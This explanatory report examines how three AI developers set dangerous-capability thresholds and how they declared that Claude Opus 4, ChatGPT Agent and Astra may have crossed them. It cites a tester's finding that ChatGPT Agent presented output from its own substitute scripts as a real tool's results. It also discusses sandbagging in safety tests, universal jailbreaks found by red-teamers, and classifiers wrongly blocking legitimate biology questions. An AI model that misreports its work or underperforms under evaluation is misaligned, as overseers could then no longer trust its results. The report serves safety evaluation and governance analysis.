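# AI developers declaring that their own models may have crossed dangerous capability thresholds

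## How developers set danger thresholds and decide that one may be crossed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three leading AI developers, each publish rules for handling models that are capable enough to do serious damage. The rules list abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describe what the company will do when a model has one of them. Since May 2025, each company has said publicly that one of its models may have such an ability.

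Anthropic was the first developer to declare that its own model may have crossed a dangerous capability threshold, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, so it released the model with stronger protections, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). In its report on the decision, Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Such a declaration is hard to interpret without knowing the procedure behind it, because the developer is saying neither that the model is dangerous nor that it is safe.

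### Where the rules came from

Such a set of rules is usually called a safety framework. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, eleven other companies have followed, and laws in California, New York and the European Union build on the idea. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind's dates from 17 May 2024, according to the version history in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

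The companies wrote these documents before they had models that called for them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company wanted a guide for recognising progress in dangerous abilities and planning its response in advance. Anthropic also hoped that other developers would copy its policy, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The company counts among the policy's successes that a public commitment forced it to do safety work that is hard to prioritise under commercial pressure.

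All three companies have since revised their rules, and Anthropic had done so eight times by July 2026. A declaration therefore refers to the wording in force when it was made, and two declarations from the same company a year apart may not mean the same thing.

### From a feared harm to a published rating

The frameworks differ more in vocabulary than in method. Each company starts from a harm, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as killing or severely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI closely tracks an area only if it can identify a plausible way for AI to cause such a harm, older tools could not have caused it, the harm would be immediate or irreversible, and the company can measure the ability involved. The measurement condition is part of the reason OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological weapons off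 its main list, since nobody can study them fully outside classified settings. The absence of a threshold therefore does not mean that the company considers the danger small.

The company uses the harm to set a capability threshold, a described level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Google does this by tracing the main foreseeable routes to the harm and identifying the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. For weapons, the description is usually based on uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources, such as a web search.

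Companies measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares its models with a world that has no generative AI. For the design of novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best AI models of 2023 as a point of comparison. Because all these baselines lie in the past, a new model can cross a threshold even if a rival's product already offers the same help.

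Developers then test the model using proxies, which are tests that stand in for the dangerous ability, because they cannot let a novice try to build a weapon with the model's help. OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from idea to release, and has experts write evaluations on the sensitive knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting that these stages require. Anthropic listed its proxies for Claude Opus 4 in the system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. They included long virology tasks, knowledge questions, red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and an uplift trial on acquiring bioweapons.

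Developers must also decide what score is worrying. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. Google DeepMind calls its main danger levels critical capability levels (CCLs) and sets an alert threshold a little below each, so that a model does not reach the level unnoticed between two rounds of testing. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it relies instead on a reasoned case for each model.

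The developer then tests the model in its most dangerous form. Some users will get around a model's refusals, and a thief who copies its weights (the numbers that make up the model) can remove the safeguards. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, on the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to get more ability out of a finished model. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for doing this, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it judged the risk of substantially underestimating the model's abilities to be low.

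Developers consider test scores but don't decide on scores alone. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which gathers slower evidence such as laboratory studies or assessments by outside evaluators. The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members and makes the decision, with or without their involvement, although the company's board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function". At all three companies, the people who first make the decision work for the company that wants to release the model.

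When a model crosses a threshold, the developer applies safeguards. These may include training the model to refuse, classifiers that screen requests and answers, account monitoring, limits on who gets access, and security against theft. The last step is publication, and developers make different commitments about it. For major releases, OpenAI commits to disclosing the scope of its testing, its results in each area and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. Anthropic also commits to publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Google's commitment is narrower and leaves the company more discretion over whether to disclose. It aims to inform government authorities if a model at a Critical Capability Level (CCL) poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and may consider telling other organisations.

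### Ruling out and establishing

This procedure may show that a model is above a threshold, show that it is below, or leave the question undecided. OpenAI was at first undecided about its model Astra. On 7 August 2026 it said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the higher of its two danger levels, for cyberattacks. After running more evaluations, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, that it now believed the model met that threshold.

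Companies respond differently when tests do not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the same results could lead one company to add safeguards and another to move its alert threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic said its rule required stronger safeguards both for models that had reached a threshold and for models it had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" one. OpenAI's obligations begin when it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, though it says it will start work on safeguards once a crossing looks likely. Google prepares a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The plan will usually contain safeguards, but it may consist of moving the alert threshold if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical capability level (CCL).

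Easy tests are better at ruling out a dangerous ability than at confirming one. A model that fails textbook virology questions could not coach a novice through virology, so the developer can stop there. A pass is much less informative, because many models that could not coach anyone would also pass. Suppose a model with the dangerous ability passes an easy test 99% of the time, a model without it passes 80% of the time, and the developer initially considers the two equally likely. A fail lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to about 5%, while a pass raises it only to about 55%.

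Few harmless models would pass a harder test, so a pass is alarming. Failing it is less reassuring than failing an easier one, because a model that fails could still give someone real help. Hard tests also tend to need human participants, laboratories and time.

Ruling out a dangerous capability gets harder as models improve. Once every new model scores near the top of the easy tests, the developer can no longer use those tests to clear a model, even though high scores on them provide very little evidence of danger. It can then build harder tests or rely more on judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic described being in this position when deciding whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

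A low score rules out danger only if the model showed what it could do in the test. OpenAI is still studying the problem of "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use. It proposes either finding a way of testing that overcomes this behaviour or assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

### An invented case: nine tests out of ten

Suppose a company fears that a model could guide someone with a year of college biology through a twenty-step laboratory procedure that produces a dangerous pathogen. It cannot test this directly, so it writes ten paper tests, each matching one step, such as choosing a method or explaining why a culture died. It decides beforehand to rule out the danger if a model passes five or fewer, reasoning that a model that fails half the tests could not guide a novice to the end. Last year's model passed three, and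 the company released it without special safeguards. The new model passes nine, so the company can no longer rule out the danger on this basis.

The old argument was that a competent coach would pass most of these tests and this model did not, so it was not a competent coach. The model now passes all but one, so that argument no longer holds. The one failure is not enough to show that the model falls short, because the novice might look that step up elsewhere, or a better prompt might get the model through it next month.

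However, the company has not shown the opposite. Ten of the twenty steps have no test at all, and they may well be the ones that require manual skill, working equipment and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. On a generous reading of the score, a novice with the model's help gets each tested step right nine times in ten. If a single error ends the attempt, the novice gets through all ten tested steps about 35% of the time. The same score is then compatible with a success rate for the whole procedure of about one in eight, if the untested steps go equally well, or about one in 3,000, if the novice has only an even chance at each of them.

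Neither figure measures uplift, because the company would also have to know how often the same novice succeeds with a textbook and a search engine. It could find out more by giving two groups of novices a harmless procedure with similar steps and letting only one group use the model. Such a trial is slow, and the harmless procedure is still a proxy for weapons work, though a much closer one than a test score. Since the model is ready for release in the meantime, adding safeguards first is sensible, but an outsider who reads "we cannot rule it out" still does not know whether the true figure is nearer to one in eight or one in 3,000. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, covers the gap between test scores and real weapons work and examines whether Anthropic's evaluations supported its decision on Claude Opus 4.

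### The three frameworks compared

Anthropic's current policy lists danger thresholds by subject rather than by numbered level. In its system cards, Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. ASL-3 is still the name of a set of safeguards. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google's April 2026 framework.

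| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of levels | Thresholds named by subject; CB-1 and CB-2 for weapons | High, then Critical | Tracked capability level, then critical capability level (CCL), with an alert threshold just before each CCL |
| Areas covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biology and chemistry; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and loss of control |
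| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "governance function" |
| What a crossing obliges the company to do | Known weapons: keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Other thresholds: carry out further plans set for each | High: security controls and, for weapons and cyberattacks, misuse safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | At a CCL: safeguards, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and internal approval before release |

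Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, a gap in the table that matters for the cases from 2026. If a model had exceptional hacking skills, OpenAI's or Google's framework could oblige the company to act, while Anthropic could choose how to respond.

The obligations are also less strict than they look in the table, because each company has allowed itself to take its rivals into account. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must say so publicly, stay more protective than that developer, and find no meaningful increase in overall risk. Google may consider what other public models can already do when it judges whether a release adds to the danger.

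Anthropic went furthest in loosening its commitments when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. The new one separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not honour in practice. That seems right as far as candour goes, but declaring that a model may have crossed a threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it did before.

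As written, OpenAI's rule for Critical models is the most demanding of the three. It is also the least finished, because it requires a halt until the company has specified safeguards, which it had not done when it wrote the rule. When the question arose with Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company needed a broader approach than the existing framework. By late September, OpenAI was proposing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward.

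## Claude Opus 4 and the first ASL-3 protections, May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, the relevant threshold was CBRN-3. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a CBRN weapon and use it. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic compared what such people could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with online resources from 2023. It assumed they had funding, up to a year and no initial specialist expertise. Anthropic did not quantify "significantly" and said it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of abilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections.

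Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3, but it had not determined whether the model had done so and was still evaluating it. It ruled out the next threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes with expert teams. It also cleared Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day under Anthropic's older ASL-2 protections.

Three months earlier, Anthropic had also judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below CBRN-3 for ASL-2, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). But that model had improved on some of the proxy tests for biological weapons. After its launch, the company decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, which turned out to be Opus 4, even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready in time and to start learning from their use.

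Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 protections for any model not shown to be far enough below a capability threshold. The protections therefore became mandatory once tests did not show this for Opus 4, although Anthropic presented activating them as a precaution that the policy allowed.

### What the tests found

The published evidence covers only biological weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and drew on analysis by government institutes in Britain and the United States. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration and does not publish those results.

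The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic put the uplift at 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7 had reached 1.53 times in an earlier round, after Deloitte updated its rubric.

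Anthropic estimated that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that uplift of five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the danger. That judgment seems right, given how small the groups were. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have given a ratio of about 2.9. Sonnet 4 would have reached 2.8 only if the control average had fallen to 15%.

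The upper level, which marked serious concern, may have been impossible for any model to reach in this trial. Epoch AI pointed out that five times the control group's 25% is 125%, which nobody can score if the scale stops at 100%. Anthropic also gave an alternative level, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also out of reach on such a scale, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

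The trial was also partly reassuring, because every participant made critical errors, and carrying out a plan also takes manual skill, access to materials and persistence. In 2024, Anthropic had run a laboratory pilot in which eight people attempted basic procedures, and it found no uplift from an earlier Claude (*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, 2025). However, the people with only the internet did surprisingly well too, which left little room for a model to help. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many had suggested, and it was co-sponsoring a larger study.

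Few developers ran human uplift trials. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of seven companies, lists only Anthropic as having run one, although Epoch AI also mentions a trial for Meta's older Llama 3.

Anthropic's second source of evidence was expert red-teaming. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the models over three days, looking for places where the models could help an attacker overcome a difficulty. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, while Sonnet 4 had improved too little to matter. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Some of Anthropic's outside testers said Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the experts had no fixed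 standard to apply and Anthropic did not publish their reports.

The third source was two virology tasks that required the model to complete many linked steps with software tools. Anthropic would treat a score below 50% as ruling out the danger and a score above 80% as confirming it, and would investigate further in between. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, based on its best results over five attempts.

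| Test | Levels Anthropic used | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%; confirmed above 80% | Below Sonnet 4 | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | Below Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Concern if the model matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 18 | 17 | 17 |
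| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |

Taken literally, the 83% result met Anthropic's own condition for saying that a model had crossed the threshold, but the company said only that the result raised its level of concern. Both of Sonnet 4's scores on the virology tasks fell in the middle zone. Anthropic noted that they were below the level for confirming the danger, but they were also too high to rule it out. Its case for clearing Sonnet 4 therefore depended on the red-teamers and the uplift trial, and the trial had used an earlier and probably less capable version of the model.

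In its decision on Opus 4, Anthropic relied on the uplift trial, the red-teaming and the virology tasks, not on the knowledge tests. Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions, which Anthropic considered unreliable because people graded them by hand. All three models beat the experts on the virology questions with images, so that test could no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

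Epoch AI concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. Epoch AI also complained that outsiders had to take most of the results on trust, since Anthropic had not published basic details such as the range of possible scores in the uplift trial, which would hardly help someone build a weapon.

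### Kaplan's account to TIME

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the danger more starkly in an interview for Perrigo's TIME article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". The worry was that a novice terrorist like the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh could make a far more destructive weapon than he otherwise could. Kaplan also said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", but he thought it was close enough that the company could not rule out the risk and should lean towards caution.

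The first of these statements goes further than the published results, in which every participant made critical errors. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it uses a probabilistic model to estimate real-world uplift from test results. Kaplan may have been referring to those estimates, but outsiders cannot check the model's assumptions.

### What the protections cost

The new protections required extra computing power and staff time from Anthropic and made the model somewhat less useful to customers. The main defence against misuse is a set of classifiers, language models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly harmless uses. It described the extra computing power they need as moderate but gave no figure.

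The classifiers also block some legitimate requests. In one experiment, Anthropic retrained them on variations of known attacks and cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. But wrongful blocking on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Most users never ask such questions, and organisations that need to can apply for an exemption after vetting. The problem persisted a year later, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of two 2026 models, that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions caused the system to switch to a weaker model.

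Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its safeguards on almost any question in a field. It set up a bounty programme that offered between $1,500 and $26,000 to anyone who reported one. A spokesperson told TIME that the programme had uncovered one universal jailbreak by the launch, and that Anthropic had paid the finder $25,000 and then patched it.

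An earlier public challenge suggests how much effort an attack might take. Anthropic asked participants to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, after about 50 hours of work on average. Anthropic warned that the classifiers on Opus 4 might be less robust because they were smaller and designed to raise fewer false alarms. It did not expect to stop every attack, and estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on 10–20% of days or fewer.

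Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person. The permission then expires. Company devices block unapproved software. Anthropic considered its limits on outbound data the most unusual control. Because the weights are very large, limiting how fast data can leave the secure systems makes the weights take longer to steal and gives the company a better chance of noticing. These limits were preliminary at launch, and Anthropic expected to tighten them. Security and related roles made up 5.2% of its staff, just within the 5–10% it had planned.

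### What the protections did not aim to stop

Anthropic built the protections around one scenario, in which an amateur gets detailed help from the model over weeks or months. It did not aim to prevent misuse unrelated to CBRN weapons, to block jailbreaks that work only on particular questions, or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that the protections were weaker against attackers who needed only a little guidance or took an approach it had not studied, but it considered such cases less likely. Kaplan told TIME that the company was targeting the worst biological weapons, such as those that might cause a pandemic, and was not trying to block every one that could kill people. The company also judged itself still vulnerable to theft by nation states.

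The policy required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interpreted this as putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm. It acknowledged that stricter readings were possible, such as one requiring it to guard against every route, but argued that these would impose disproportionate burdens. The company wrote the standard, interpreted it and decided that it had met it. As Perrigo noted, no regulator checked the result, and breaking the policy carried no outside penalty except possible damage to Anthropic's reputation.

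### The change to the security standard

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The old wording had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people the company had to guard against. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Critics objected that the company had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it, and suspected that it had not been meeting the old one.

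The criticism about timing is correct. Anthropic lists the change and its date in the policy's public log and calls it a "minor revision". It reasoned that the CBRN-3 scenarios involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is plausible for this threshold but not conclusive, because Anthropic also wrote in its report on the activation that stolen weights could give an attacker the persistent, unrestricted access it was most worried about. The argument also doesn't explain why Anthropic made the change when it did.

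The suspicion that Anthropic broke its own policy remains unproven. The policy required ASL-3 protections, or temporary measures to reduce the risk, once the company could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic does not appear to have published when it reached that conclusion about Opus 4, so outsiders cannot tell whether the old standard ever applied to the model.

The new wording later caused a second dispute. In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, Habryka argued that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams. He said senior executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could give such a team physical access to the machines that run Claude, though he thought such a theft unlikely but not implausible. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company also applied ASL-3 protections in its partners' cloud environments. According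 to Habryka, Clinton added that the May change addressed the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the policy did not cover this scenario, because at this level of ability the company was mainly worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists. On this reading, people at other companies can count as insiders, and Habryka estimated that the exclusion might cover 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of the 50 to 100 he had assumed. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, but he said he did not know why the definition referred to systems that process weights instead of to the weights themselves.

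On 31 March 2025, less than two months before the release, Anthropic dropped another commitment, which was to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels. So when it ruled out the CBRN-4 threshold for Opus 4, it had described that threshold in outline but was no longer committed to having defined the tests for it.

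### The question Anthropic left open

At launch, Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model proved below the CBRN-3 threshold. It does not appear to have ever published a conclusion on whether the model was below it. For the updated Opus 4.1, the *Claude 4.1 System Card* puts the tests for ruling out the next level first and lists the ASL-3 tests as additional. In September 2025, the company still said it could not confidently rule out the danger, and only the Opus 4 family had the new protections.

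Anthropic then extended the protections to other models. By February 2026, Sonnet 4 was its most capable model still under ASL-2, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Determining whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold would by then have made little practical difference, because all its more capable models were under ASL-3 anyway. Anthropic rated the overall risk from known chemical and biological weapons, with its protections in place, as "very low but not negligible".

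Anthropic's language also became firmer during 2026, after it replaced CBRN-3 with the narrower CB-1, which leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons. The company said it treats Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

The harder judgement is now whether a model has crossed CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, says Anthropic's testing has shifted to that threshold because the company already accepts that several of its models can help novices with known weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

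## ChatGPT Agent and OpenAI's High rating for biology, from July 2025

On 18 June 2025, four weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its upcoming models to reach High, the lower of its two danger levels, for biology. OpenAI did not say when. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that he expected some successors of the reasoning model o3 to reach that level. He was more worried about amateurs reproducing threats that experts already know than about entirely new ones.

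OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent 29 days later, on 17 July, and gave it a High rating for biology. The model belongs to the same family as o3. It combines two earlier products, one that researches a topic across many websites and one that operates a web browser, and it can also run code.

The forecast was right, but OpenAI was predicting its own decision, probably about a product it was already testing. It also declared less than it had predicted, since in June it expected models to reach High and in July it said only that it would treat ChatGPT Agent as High.

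### The threshold and the wording

A model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High threshold for not specifying whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. People who agree about what a model can do could therefore still disagree about whether it is High.

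In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It called the High rating precautionary, reasoning that earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High and the new one was slightly better. OpenAI thought that a series of improvements that each looked minor could together take a model over the threshold. The rating also covers chemical weapons, but OpenAI bases it on biology tests because it considers biological threats more severe.

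OpenAI did not identify a result that decided ChatGPT Agent's High rating, or explain what results would have kept the model below High. Anthropic had explained its decision on Opus 4 mainly by citing an uplift trial whose result came too close to a limit.

### What the tests found

On its own question-based tests, OpenAI compared the model with earlier models and, in most cases, with human experts. The comparisons included versions trained not to refuse and versions that could browse the web.

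| Test | Human comparison | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about five stages of making a biological weapon | None given | Above 20% at every stage, as was o3 with browsing |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions with images | Average of 40% | Above the average, but no better than earlier models |
| 108 questions on repairing faulty laboratory protocols | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% | Best of the models, but below both |
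| Questions on unwritten know-how and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile PhD expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | Between the two, as were the other models |

ChatGPT Agent outscored every earlier model only on the protocol questions. That test had also been a problem, because a model with web access can look up answers instead of working them out. OpenAI had previously reported 43% for o3 with browsing, just above the median expert, and lowered the figure after doing more to remove the effect of looking up answers. The virology questions no longer separated dangerous models from harmless ones, since even the much older GPT-4o beat the human average.

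Eight staff from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a version of ChatGPT Agent that did not refuse requests. They found it about as good as o3 on most tasks but better on those that involved finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard questions, chosen because their answers were scattered across the scientific literature, ChatGPT Agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. It got none right of the 15 hard questions that SecureBio took from its virology test. It scored lower than o3 on two other tests, but the product had apparently changed during the testing and begun to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of researching at length.

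The model's results on SecureBio's practical tasks were also uneven. It wrote near-perfect code for designing DNA fragments. It partly succeeded at a task that, if completed, would let a malicious user bypass an established control and obtain a pathogen. When it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's real results. Two SecureBio virologists who questioned the model for about ten hours were more concerned. They found that it cited obscure papers better than its predecessors did and could handle background, experimental design and protocols in a single request.

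OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the unrestricted model. They rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10, and thought it could substantially help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skill and judgement, and that the model's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. They saw the main danger as a resourceful novice who persisted despite such setbacks.

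On balance, the case for the High rating rested more on these expert judgements than on the scores. The experts thought ChatGPT Agent would most help people with more training than the threshold requires, which fits OpenAI's admission that it had no definitive evidence about novices.

### The trial of novices

OpenAI ran a written trial with novices. It first tried the method on experienced red-teamers without a biosafety background, then hired contractors trained in science or technical fields other than biology. Participants had at least a day to get used to ChatGPT Agent before taking two one-hour quizzes, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing either anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. They took one quiz with search engines and other resources but no language model, and the other with ChatGPT Agent.

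Participants averaged 50.5% on the abrin quiz with the model and 44.7% without it. On the anthrax quiz, they averaged 36.9% with the model and 37.8% without it. Each average came from 33 to 48 people.

OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, which it set at 0.6 standard deviations. It tested whether the model's effect was greater than that and obtained p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Values so close to 1 mean that the observed effects were well below the benchmark, which is evidence against a large effect. The data are much less informative about a moderate effect, since the published margins of error are compatible with anything from a loss of about three points on the abrin quiz to a gain of about 15.

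The low scores are not clear evidence against a High rating, because the participants used a pre-release version of the product with safeguards on, and the rating concerns the model without them. OpenAI accordingly reported the trial under its tests of safeguards and used it to argue that novices were unlikely to piece together dangerous information from harmless-looking requests. The scores might mean that the safeguards worked, or that the model would have been little help even without them. A third group using the unrestricted model could have shown which explanation was right.

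An hour-long quiz is also very different from the misuse OpenAI was concerned about, in which someone probes a model for weeks or months. In June, the company had mentioned laboratory studies in which novices would attempt harmless stand-in tasks. Such a study would have tested the threshold more directly, but the ChatGPT Agent system card does not include one.

The null result is therefore compatible with the rating, and the mixed results elsewhere were enough for a company that wanted to be cautious. OpenAI arguably did more than its framework required, since it had not found that the model had crossed the threshold.

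The same reasoning would also have covered o3, which OpenAI still placed below High in June. The two models were close on most tests. By July, OpenAI had finished safeguards that it considered sufficient, and its framework does not allow it to release a High model without them. That rule gives the company a reason to hold back the label until the safeguards are ready. Nothing published shows that this determined the timing, but the test results alone do not explain why OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High and not o3.

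### What the rating switched on

OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed, actionable help on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A fast automated classifier also checks all traffic, including users' messages, the model's use of outside tools and its final answers. It passes anything related to biology to a second monitor, a reasoning model, which determines whether the user may see the response.

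In addition to the monitors, OpenAI scans conversations to find suspicious accounts, has specialists review them, bans offenders and may inform the police in extreme cases. It also set up a team to patch newly discovered jailbreaks and a bounty programme for people who report them. It controls access to the model's weights and planned a less restricted version for vetted researchers.

Heidecke had said in June that these systems needed "near perfection" and that even one failure in 100,000 would be too many. No single layer came close to that standard in OpenAI's tests, which it had deliberately made hard. The trained model gave unsafe answers to about 12% of the prompts that biology experts had written to defeat it, compared with 22% for an earlier model, o4-mini. The fast classifier missed 4% of biology content, and the reasoning monitor missed about 16% of the dangerous material in its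 set of difficult cases. OpenAI relied on the combination of layers and on having weeks or months to catch someone who kept trying.

Outside testers also found weaknesses in the combined system. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds of testing that worked on early versions of the product. It had access that an attacker would lack, including to OpenAI's policy text and the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI patched all seven but had not yet given the institute the updated system for further testing when it published the card. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the heavy reliance on monitoring could be a single point of failure, but judged ChatGPT Agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models.

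### Barak's defence and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's assessment

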